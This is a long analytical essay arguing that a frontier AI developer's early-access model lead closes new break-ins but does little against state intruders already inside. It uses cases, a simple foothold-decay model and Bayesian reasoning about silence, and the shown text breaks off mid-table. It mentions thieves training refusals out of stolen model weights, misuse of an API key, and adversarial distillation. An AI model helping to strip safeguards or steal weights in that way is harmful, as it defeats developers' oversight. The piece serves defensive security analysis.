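# Why a defender's AI lead does not remove state intruders already inside

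## The claim and the terms it uses

The companies that build the most capable AI models can use each new model to defend their own networks before anyone else can use it to attack them. The claim is that this head start helps mainly against break-ins that have not happened yet. A foreign state that got in earlier may still have a hidden way back in, a stolen password, or tampered hardware, and a stronger model helps the defender much less against those.

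### Weights, and why a state would want them

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model performs well. The finished numbers are called its *weights*, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief would still need computers to run it on and would need to know the model's architecture (the structure that the numbers fill), though RAND thought a thief might infer this from the weights. These are 2024 prices for models long since overtaken, but theft is attractive because running a model costs so much less than training one.

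Money is only part of what is at stake when model weights are stolen. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the developer's other protections then stop working. The developer cannot monitor a copy that runs on someone else's machines, and the thief can train away any refusals built into it. Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights lose their value as soon as the next model comes out. Nevo said that depends on the thief's purpose. A state in a technological race might still gain years, and someone who wants to do one terrible thing with a model does not care that a better one exists. A further consequence is that, if weights go stale, lasting access to the developer's systems is worth more than a single theft, because it offers a chance to steal every successor model too.

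### An intruder in an office network

Suppose a clerk at a forty-person accounting firm types her password into a forged login page in March, and an intruder uses it to sign in through the firm's remote-access gateway. Within a week he has created a second account, named to look like a printer's, and installed a program on the file server that contacts him every night. The clerk's password, the printer account and the nightly program are each a *foothold*, which is a way for an intruder to return without breaking in again. In May the firm resets all staff passwords and restarts the server after an update. The clerk's old password no longer works, but the printer account and the nightly program do. This ability to survive restarts, updates or password changes is called *persistence*.

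In November a technician notices the file server sending data abroad at three in the morning. The eight months between the first entry and this discovery are the intruder's *dwell time*. The technician deletes the nightly program and reports the matter closed, but the next day the intruder logs in using the printer's account. *Eviction* means removing every foothold, so that he must break in again. The firm can hardly be sure it has done that unless it knows how many footholds there were. Its *telemetry*, the logs of sign-ins and network traffic, goes back only ninety days, so nobody can now reconstruct what he did in March.

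*Containment* limits what an intruder can reach or send out, whether or not anyone has evicted him. For example, if the payroll files sit on a machine that only two computers can reach and that cannot send anything to the internet, an intruder may stay in the network for years without getting them.

An intruder can have a foothold without using it, as the SolarWinds operation shows. In that operation, which began in 2019, a group that investigators link to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in the updates of a widely used software product. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that about 18,000 organisations installed the backdoor, and that the group then chose somewhat more than 200 of them for further malware. The group seems never to have used the backdoor in the rest. The estimated dwell time was about 14 months, and the victims included Microsoft, the Pentagon and the security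 company FireEye.

### Early access

*Early access* is the use of a model by its developer, or by partners the developer chooses, before general release. It became a deliberate security policy in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company judged that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's staff had already used it for several weeks and found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an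 operating system known for its security.

By 2 June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later the company released a model of the same class to everyone (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The public version, Fable 5, came with safeguards against misuse. The restricted version, Mythos 5, was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted.

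That split has lasted. In October, Anthropic set up three tiers of access for security teams that pass its vetting (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026), while its public models still block most cybersecurity work. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported the next restricted release on 10 November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, this too is the same model as its public counterpart, Fable 5.2. Early access also depends on governments. The United States suspended access to Mythos 5 for a time under export controls, and Anthropic then restored it for a set of American organisations.

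OpenAI took a somewhat broader approach. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, it checks who a defender is and then relaxes the filters that would otherwise block the work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted defenders, responded to 95% of test requests for advanced cybersecurity work, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%. With Daybreak Blue, a middle tier of access, the figure was only 2%. "Access" can therefore mean very different things, and a defender in the wrong tier may get hardly more help with such work than the public does.

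A developer's own lead starts earlier than any of these programmes. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 7 August that the company could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. During those weeks OpenAI could use Astra on its own systems while outsiders waited for its release.

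Anthropic expected its Glasswing partners, who were early users of the models, to search code for flaws, test finished programs, secure individual machines and run simulated attacks. The programme's headline figures are counts of flaws. The June announcement lists automated threat detection and response among further things such models can do, but Anthropic gave no count of intruders found.

### How long a lead lasts

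A *capability lead* is the period in which a defender can use a stronger model than its attackers can. The lead can continue after the model's public release, because the public version refuses most of what an attacker would ask for. It ends when attackers can use an equally capable model without such refusals, most likely an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and modify.

The research group Epoch AI measures that gap. Its *Open-weight models* lists an estimate from 16 October 2026 in which the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers slightly older open models and puts them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most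 of 2025. About half a year is a fair working estimate of the gap, which seems to be narrowing. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months.

If the lead lasts six to seven months from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, it runs out in October or November 2026. By then Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.2. The lead is therefore better understood as a gap that each new model reopens, which counts in its favour. But an advanced intruder can outlast several leads in a row. The SolarWinds intruders went undetected for about twice as long as the present gap, and RAND wrote that most advanced intruders persist for years before discovery.

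An attacker half a year behind can still do harm. Epoch AI also reported that GLM 5.3 had used published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

The open-weight figure is closer to an upper limit on how far behind a state is than to an estimate. Any state with enough computers can download and run the best open model, so it need not be further behind than that. It may well be less far behind, because it does not have to publish the models it builds. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), an essay otherwise favourable to early access, warns that a country such as China could develop its own frontier hacking models or take them by adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The essay presents this as a possibility and offers no measurement. Probably none is available,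 because outsiders cannot test a secret model.

States also have stocks of vulnerabilities that they acquired without AI. Chinese rules require researchers and companies with any presence in the country to report the vulnerabilities they find to the government, and Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the government passes them to its offensive hacking organisations. If a state already has a foothold from which it can copy a developer's newest weights, the developer has no lead over that state.

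### Attackers with decades of preparation

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions in full. The figures below are rough upper bounds.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What the attacker starts with |
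|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure; no access for outside groups, significant access for insiders |
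| OC4: standard operations by leading state groups | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State resources, plus "state-level infrastructure and access developed over decades" |

The last column matters most here. RAND's definitions rule out any access to the target before the operation begins for amateurs, lone professionals and outside criminal groups. They do not rule it out for the two state classes, and the definition of the top class, OC5, includes access built up over a long time. RAND pairs each class with a level of protection, so a developer that aims to withstand OC5 has to plan for an opponent that began preparing long before the developer had anything worth stealing.

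OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so no state has spent decades inside either. Access that old must be in what surrounds them: telephone networks (as in the Salt Typhoon intrusions), suppliers, common software, perhaps people. The classes came from consultation with experts. They describe what a state could bring to an operation, and are not evidence that any state has got into a given company. But they do explain why the cost of one more break-in is a poor guide to the danger. RAND pointed out that once a state has paid for its infrastructure, it can mount a further attack for much less than the full cost of building the capability.

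### The argument in premises

Anthropic hopes that programmes like Glasswing will bring about "a permanent advantage for defenders". The argument that such an advantage would leave existing intruders largely in place has four steps:

1. A state may have entered a developer's systems, or those of its suppliers, before the lead began.
2. The lead mostly closes ways in. The model finds flaws, and defenders fix them before an attacker can use them.
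3. Finding and removing an intruder depends on things that a better model does not supply, such as logs that somebody kept, or hardware that somebody can inspect.
4. So the lead is of limited value against a state that is already inside.

The probability that "may" stands for in premise 1 matters a good deal. If the chance of an existing foothold is one in a hundred, a developer can reasonably put nearly all its effort into keeping people out, but that would be reckless if the chance is one in two.

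Premise 2 describes how developers and their partners have mostly used the lead so far, and that could change. Ee and Kraprayoon want developers to build tools for threat hunting (searching the records for an intruder when no alarm has gone off) and automated incident response, as well as for finding flaws. Someone who believes in the lead therefore has the most room to dispute premise 3. A model that reads a year of sign-in records overnight might spot the accounting firm's false printer at once, but it could not read the records from March, which the firm no longer has.

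"Limited" in the conclusion still allows for some value, because footholds can fail. A state that loses its last one must break in again, and every flaw closed by then makes that harder. A reader could also accept all three premises and still worry less. If containment keeps the weights out of an intruder's reach, a developer can fail to evict him and still keep its most valuable asset. Premises 1 to 3 are factual claims, and each is tested separately below.

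## Why closing ways in does not remove existing access

The second premise, that a capability lead mostly closes ways in, is based on what defenders have done with early access so far. Fixing a flaw keeps out people who would have used it later, but an intruder who has already used it to get in has probably set up another way back.

### What defenders have done with early access

In May 2026 Anthropic described part of Glasswing's total of more than 10,000 serious flaws. The network company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. One release from the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

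Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them, especially in open-source software, where volunteers often write the patches. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects with Mythos Preview, which rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws, 1,094 of them serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic's main explanation was that maintainers customarily get 90 days, most of which had not yet passed.

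By November the 90 days had long passed for those early reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger and 217 marked as fixed, only 15 of them since September. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and its count is a harsh measure. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) pointed out that the ledger covers only open-source projects, so it omits whatever Microsoft or Cisco quietly repair in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) relays a better figure from Anthropic, that maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, but this is still only about 12%. The two tallies probably count different things.

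A developer's own systems matter more to the risk of stolen weights than open-source libraries do, and their record of fixes looks better. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models. This is plausible because a company can fix its own code without waiting for volunteer maintainers. But the article does not break down the issues, so outsiders cannot tell how many an attacker could have used.

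In October, Anthropic went beyond patching single flaws and had Claude look through 25 open-source projects for ways to shrink their attack surface, meaning everything an outsider can reach and try to abuse. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the researcher Halvar Flake calling this "the one thing that reliably works". Like patching, this keeps people out. The nearest thing to catching an intruder in Anthropic's May update is a case at a partner bank, where the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had taken over a customer's email account.

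### The case for the head start, and some doubts

Supporters of the lead argue that defenders have limited time to use it. According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, most assessments suggest that China already has comparable models or will have them in slightly less than a year. Any flaw that defenders find and patch before then is closed to every later attacker. But if defenders keep working at human speed, attackers will be able to exploit flaws faster than anyone can deploy patches. CSIS therefore wants defenders to patch quickly now, then use AI to watch networks continuously and repair them.

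Ee and Kraprayoon describe the same idea as an "adaptation buffer", the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its general availability. Society can use that period to prepare. They compare early access to a quarantine, which slows the arrival of new cases until hospitals can cope, and they acknowledge that a buffer only provides time. China's "zero Covid" policy gave the country about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than Western ones and few of the elderly took them, so a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended. The essay does not extend the comparison to people who are already ill, whom a quarantine does not cure, just as closing ways in does not remove intruders who already have access.

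This is a good argument about new break-ins. One fix to a widely used library protects everyone who installs it, and it may also close a vulnerability that a state had been saving for later. Continuous monitoring is the part of the CSIS plan that could affect intruders who are already inside, but the report is more cautious about it, acknowledging that the strongest results so far come from controlled or pilot settings.

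Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), doubts that AI will favour defenders even against new attacks. The most capable AI is expensive to run, and a defender has to run it over everything an attacker might touch, while the attacker can spend the same money on one promising target. AI may also eventually carry out whole attacks at machine speed. When an AI tool fails, an attacker who tolerates collateral damage can try again, but a defender may have broken a system that customers depend on.

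The point about cost seems weakest for frontier developers, which own more computing power than almost anyone. The point about automation has grown stronger since September 2025, when Withers judged that models struggled with long, multistep operations. AISI has since reported that Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated multistep attacks from start to finish. But CSIS and Withers are mostly arguing about who will reach the next flaw first, and a state that got in two years ago does not need another flaw to keep its access.

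### Why a patch leaves a backdoor in place

Suppose a company's remote-access gateway has a bug that lets someone run any command on it by sending a specially formed request. In February an intruder uses such a request to add an administrator account, copy the file of stored passwords, and install a small program that starts whenever the gateway boots.

In August an AI model finds the mistake. The manufacturer writes a patch, and the company installs it the same day, the best response anyone could hope for. The update replaces the faulty program file with a corrected one, so the special request stops working.

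The intruder can still sign in with his administrator account after the update, because the account is in the gateway's list of users. Updates deliberately leave that list alone, since customers would not install updates that deleted their staff's accounts. The copied passwords are on the intruder's own computer, which the update cannot reach, and they work until somebody changes them. The small program is a separate file, and an update normally replaces only the manufacturer's files, so the program usually remains.

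A patch sometimes removes intruders. The update may overwrite the file where they hid their code, or a restart may clear code they kept only in memory. They may also have relied on the flaw to get back in each time. But careful intruders plan for updates, and some implants survive even a full reinstallation.

A defender who discovers a flaw learns that a way in existed, but not whether anyone used it. Anyone who found the OpenBSD flaw before Mythos Preview did had up to 27 years to use it.

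### The Barracuda gateways

Barracuda Networks sells the Email Security Gateway, an appliance that screens a company's incoming mail. A flaw in the software that checked attachments for malware let outsiders run commands on the appliance. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that attackers began exploiting the flaw in October 2022. Rapid7's *CVE-2023-2868* (2023) traced exploitation back to at least November.

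Barracuda released a patch on 20 May 2023. Dark Reading's *Barracuda Warns ESG Appliances Need Urgent Rip & Replace* reports that it followed the patch with a script meant to counter the intruders' access. On 30 May it published details of what the attackers had left behind. The Australian response team AUSCERT summarised these as malware that gave persistent backdoor access, along with signs that data had left the appliances. On 6 June, Barracuda gave up on cleaning the affected appliances and told customers to replace them at once, "regardless of patch version level". It supplied the replacements free and stressed that attackers had not reached every appliance.

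Barracuda's advice did not explain why owners should replace a device they could wipe and reinstall. ADMIN Magazine's *Barracuda Urges Replacement of ESG Devices* quotes Rapid7's guess, inferred from the advice itself, that the malware sat at a level low enough to survive wiping. Barracuda may instead have been unsure which appliances its script had cleaned, and preferred new hardware to that uncertainty. In either case the manufacturer, with full knowledge of its own product, did not trust a patch and a clean-up script to remove the intruders.

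A strong model might have helped Barracuda a great deal, depending on when it found the flaw. If it had found the flaw in September 2022, a prompt patch would have prevented the intrusions. If it had found the flaw in January 2023, the patch would have protected every appliance that the attackers had not yet reached, but the owners of the rest would have faced the same problem as they did in June. Replacing an appliance removed whatever was on it, but not the copies of any data that the attackers had already taken.

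### A model of how footholds come and go

Some simple mathematics makes the point more exact. Let F be the number of footholds that intruders hold in a network. Let a be the number of new ones they gain per day, and r the rate at which existing ones disappear, whether because a defender finds them or because the machine they sit on goes to scrap. Then

dF/dt = a − rF

The average foothold lasts 1/r days. If a and r stay fixed, F settles at a/r, where losses balance gains. A lead that only closes ways in lowers a and leaves r as it was. If it lowers a all the way to zero, the solution is

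F(t) = F(0) · e^(−rt)

so existing footholds fade at the rate r and no faster.

The following numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them for an AI developer. Suppose the number of footholds at the start follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent, scattered events) with a mean of 4. Suppose also that the average foothold lasts 400 days and the lead lasts 200 days, roughly the present gap between the best closed and open models. Finally, suppose the lead cuts *a* to zero, which is a generous assumption because patches can't stop a bribed employee.

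Each foothold then has a chance of e^(−200/400), or about 61%, of outlasting the lead. The mean number of footholds falls from 4 to 4e^(−0.5) ≈ 2.43. The number left is still Poisson, so the chance that none remains is e^(−2.43), or about 9%. If the lead also doubles r, the mean falls to 4e^(−1) ≈ 1.47 and the chance that none remains rises to about 23%.

The table adds some comparisons. Its rows with continuing new footholds assume that 4 was the balance point, which means one new foothold every 100 days.

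| What the lead does for 200 days | Mean number left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 2% |
| Doubles the removal rate only | 2.7 | 6% |
| Stops all new footholds only | 2.4 | 9% |
| Stops all new footholds and doubles the removal rate | 1.5 | 23% |
| Stops all new footholds and cuts the average life from 400 days to 55 | 0.1 | 90% |

In this model, stopping every new foothold helps slightly more than doubling the removal rate. But a, the rate of new footholds, cannot go below zero. A defender who closed every way in, which no one has managed, would still have a 91% chance of having an intruder in the network at the end of the lead. Any further reduction has to come from raising r, the removal rate. To be 90% sure of a clean network within the 200 days, the defender would have to remove footholds about seven times as fast as before.

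The model leaves out at least two effects, one that helps the defender and one that helps the intruder. Footholds do not vanish independently, because an investigator who finds one often follows it to the others, so the chance of removing them all is higher than in the table. An intruder who is inside can also plant new footholds without breaking in again. This adds a term bF to the equation, where b is the rate at which each foothold leads to another. If b is larger than r, the number of footholds grows even with every outside way in closed.

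A starting mean of 4 also assumes that an intruder is almost certainly present. The mathematics cannot establish whether that is a fair assumption for AI developers.

### The reply that footholds decay

A supporter of the lead can accept all of this and point to the exponent, because footholds do fade. Companies replace laptops, rebuild servers and retire old software, and each change may remove a foothold. If successive new models keep the ways in closed, 200 days is too short a period to judge by.

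The reply is right that stopping new entry makes a clean network more likely over time. With the same illustrative numbers, and with all new entry stopped permanently, the chance of a clean network reaches 50% after a little under two years and 90% after about four. Keeping new intruders out for four years would be a real achievement, and it would end most existing access even if no one found a single intruder.

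This argument has two weaknesses. First, an average life of 400 days can hide large differences between footholds. If two of the four last 100 days on average and the other two last 700, the network looks better at first because the short-lived ones soon go, but the chance that none remains after four years is 78% instead of 90%. The footholds that survive longest are in equipment that nobody replaces, and Ee and Kraprayoon note that vulnerable hardware can stay in service for decades. Second, replacing equipment can fail to remove a foothold. A company that moves to new servers usually copies its user accounts across, including any that an intruder made.

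Intruders could also steal a model's weights before the network is clean. They may need only one working foothold for long enough to copy the weights. If a developer expects its most dangerous models within the next year or two, a clean network in 2030 would come too late to protect them.

### The cost of hurried patching

Patching quickly also carries a risk of outages, which became visible in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA), all within about a week. They seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The US government said it had no indication that the failures were connected or that attackers had caused them.

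The NSA's case is the best documented. NSANet, which its staff use to exchange classified information, was disrupted for three days. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, reported that patches to PHP, a common programming language, caused the disruption. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up as expected after patching. The agency referred to "routine maintenance", according to ABC News' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026).

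It is less clear how far AI was to blame. Clayton and other officials told a House committee that patching had caused outages, but they did not say that AI had found the flaws. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reported that mainly members of Congress made that link. A congressional official quoted in *AI May Be Breaking Everything Because It’s Finding Too Many Things* (Gil, 2026) described organisations pushing through more patches at once than their systems could handle. That account is believable for the week as a whole, but it is second-hand. In the NSA's case, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reported on 18 November that nobody had yet established whether a person or an AI had found the PHP flaw.

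Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, told Starks's outlet that more frequent outages were possible but that rapid patching was vital to the security of all IT systems. He is probably right if the only danger is the next break-in. Officials also said they had seen no attackers exploiting the time it takes to patch.

When an intruder is already inside, a rush to patch can slow their removal, because patching and hunting for intruders draw on the same people. The engineers who test updates and restore crashed networks are often the ones who would otherwise investigate suspicious signs, such as a printer that has an account. Suppose that in the example above the rush to patch stops all new entry but takes so much of their time that the removal rate halves. The defender then ends the 200 days with a mean of 3.1 footholds instead of 2.4, and the chance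 of a clean network falls from 9% to 4%.

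## Are state intruders already inside AI developers?

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed that a foreign state has, or ever had, a foothold in a frontier developer's network. The evidence for premise 1, that a state may have got in before the lead began, is therefore indirect. It consists of confirmed breaches by people who apparently did not work for a state, documented attempts by states to obtain AI work, and assertions that states are already inside. These assertions are the most alarming evidence and the hardest to check.

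### Confirmed breaches

The best-known breach happened at OpenAI in early 2023. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint from the New York Times, describes how a hacker got into the company's internal messaging and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They thought the hacker was a private person and knew of no link to any foreign state, and they did not inform the FBI.

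The public learned of the breach in July 2024, fifteen months after the staff, because two people described it anonymously to the newspaper. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* noted that OpenAI had not confirmed the details. The executives may well have been right about the hacker, but outsiders have only their belief to go on. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, took the breach more seriously and wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and others from stealing its secrets.

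Anthropic has confirmed a different kind of breach. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a company's models. They then used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. An API key does not give its holder the weights. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but by then it had been open for several weeks.

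*AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, September 2026) reported a break-in that was part of a bug-hunting programme. None of these cases suggests that a state was involved, but they matter because people with far fewer resources than a state got in.

One further case could be more serious. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) lists a listening device found in an OpenAI meeting room among the events that have put spying on Silicon Valley's agenda. The discovery alone does not show who planted it. If a state did, this would be the closest case yet to a confirmed foothold, although a device in a meeting room picks up conversations, not model weights.

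### What states have tried

The evidence that states want what the developers have is much better. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to the country's critical infrastructure. Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. His ministry runs Chinese intelligence, so the officials who would order a theft evidently know which models matter.

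The same month, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that China-based companies were distilling American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Distillation needs only a model's answers, which any customer can collect, so it is evidence of motive but not of intruders inside the developers. Other cases involve insiders or break-ins. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and the hacking group UNC6508 has shown an interest in AI research.

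The most quoted numbers come from CrowdStrike (2026), which sells protection against such intrusions. In June it reported that groups linked to China carried out more than 58% of state-sponsored "targeted intrusions" against the technology sector, which it called the world's most targeted industry. One of these groups, which CrowdStrike calls Murky Panda, affected more than 340 American organisations in one password-spraying campaign (trying a few common passwords on many accounts). CrowdStrike also attributed 47% of state-sponsored "interactive intrusions", in which a person works inside the victim's systems by hand, to a North Korean group whose members take remote IT jobs under false identities. The two percentages total more than 100, so they must be shares of different totals.

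These figures are poor evidence about AI developers in particular. The technology sector includes thousands of companies that have never trained a model, and we cannot tell from a share of intrusions how many there were. CrowdStrike can also count only the intrusions that somebody noticed. More suggestively, the same release reports that criminals who break in and then sell the access advertised access to 277 technology organisations, nearly 30% more than before. A state could buy access this way instead of breaking in itself, although CrowdStrike does not report that any of the 277 was a frontier developer.

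Before its stock-market listing in November, Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to do so. According to Constantin, the company also warned in its filing that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join. The disclosure is unusually direct for a developer, but it concerns attempts to get in and does not identify who sent the applicants.

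### The claim that every lab is "almost certainly" penetrated

Harris and Harris (2025) make the strongest claim. In April 2025, they wrote in *America's Superintelligence Project* that all of America's frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party), and that other powers have probably got in as well. The brothers run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security. They spent a year on the report and interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals, former government hackers, and researchers and executives at the top labs. They also toured data centres with former special forces soldiers.

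These are the right people to ask. During an earlier investigation, lab insiders told the brothers that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher passed on a running joke that his lab was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did. But the interviewees are anonymous, and several of the quotations are guesses. A former Pentagon technology official spoke of how compromised one lab, which the report does not name, "might be". A former OpenAI researcher said the company's leaders know China has "probably" penetrated them, but added that this was a guess about the leaders' thinking.

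In Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the brothers also say they learned of an attack on a top American technology company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property. If a state was responsible, the attack would come close to showing that state intruders are already inside one company. Perrigo does not identify the company, the date or the attacker, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

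The public cases that the report cites are easier to check, but they prove less. A Chinese group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, but Harris and Harris do not claim that the attempt worked. They also cite Ding, who was an insider at Google, and the theft of a cryptographic key from Microsoft, which is at least as much a supplier to a developer as a developer itself. They also argue that data centres depend on Chinese-made parts. All this makes it plausible that China could get into a frontier lab, and perhaps likely that it has got into at least one. It does not show that China has "almost certainly" got into "all" of them. If "almost certainly" means 95%, then the chance for each lab, including the best defended, has to be at least 95%. The passages that the brothers redacted may contain better evidence, but outside readers cannot give it any weight.

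Independent experts said little publicly. Greg Allen of CSIS told Perrigo that criminal gangs had already hacked their way to Nvidia's intellectual property and that Chinese intelligence is far more capable. His comments support the view that China could get in, but he did not say that it had. A former OpenAI researcher had told the brothers about two weaknesses that a state could use to steal weights, one of which stayed open for months after somebody reported it internally. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared "outdated". When Gladstone made similar claims a year earlier, the State Department, which had worked with the firm, told The Washington Times (2024) that the firm's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views.

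Arnold (2025) repeated the claim in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, writing that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to weights and architectures. His source was the Gladstone report, so the two should count as one piece of evidence. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* describes an organised Chinese campaign of theft and sabotage, but the institute is an advocacy group and the methods it lists include distillation, which doesn't require an intruder.

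### What the developers say about their own security

Developers have said more about their ability to stop a state than about whether one has already got in. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of RAND's five levels of protection. Level 3 corresponds to protection against crime syndicates (OC3), and levels 4 and 5 to protection against states. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, as saying that they are "not even fully" at level 3. Rosen wants them to isolate their systems from outside networks and restrict employees' access, though she concedes that both steps could slow their research.

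*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise score, but Anthropic had already conceded most of RAND's point in its own August risk report. There it put sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use new chains of unknown flaws, "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer meets that standard. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so this admission deserves more weight than a vendor's warning.

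OpenAI has hired from the CIA, appointed a former FBI official as head of corporate security in August 2025, and walled off parts of its offices. It told the Financial Times that it treats the protection of its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for jobs that involve watching its own staff.

Several of these defences are recent, so they were not in place to stop earlier intruders. In June 2024 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the New York Times that the theft of the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. An intruder who got in that summer would have faced the security of a company that held this view.

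Still, a poorly protected developer may never have had an intruder, so poor protection is not evidence of one in the way that a strange account or an unexplained file would be.

### What silence proves

The lack of reports of state intruders inside AI developers is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have been likely to notice and disclose them.

Take an illustrative developer that puts the chance of a state intruder in its network at 30%. It runs a search that would find an intruder 40% of the time if one were there, and that never raises a false alarm. The search finds nothing. Now imagine 1,000 developers in the same position. Of the 300 with an intruder, the search catches 120 and misses 180. The other 700 are clean. So 880 developers get a clean result, and 180 of them have an intruder anyway, which is about 20%. In general, if p is the probability before the search and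 d is the chance that the search finds an intruder who is there,

P(intruder | clean search) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The table gives the result for other assumptions. Its last row starts from 95%, one way of reading "almost certainly".

| Probability before the search | Search finds 10% of intruders | Finds 40% | Finds 80% | Finds 95% |
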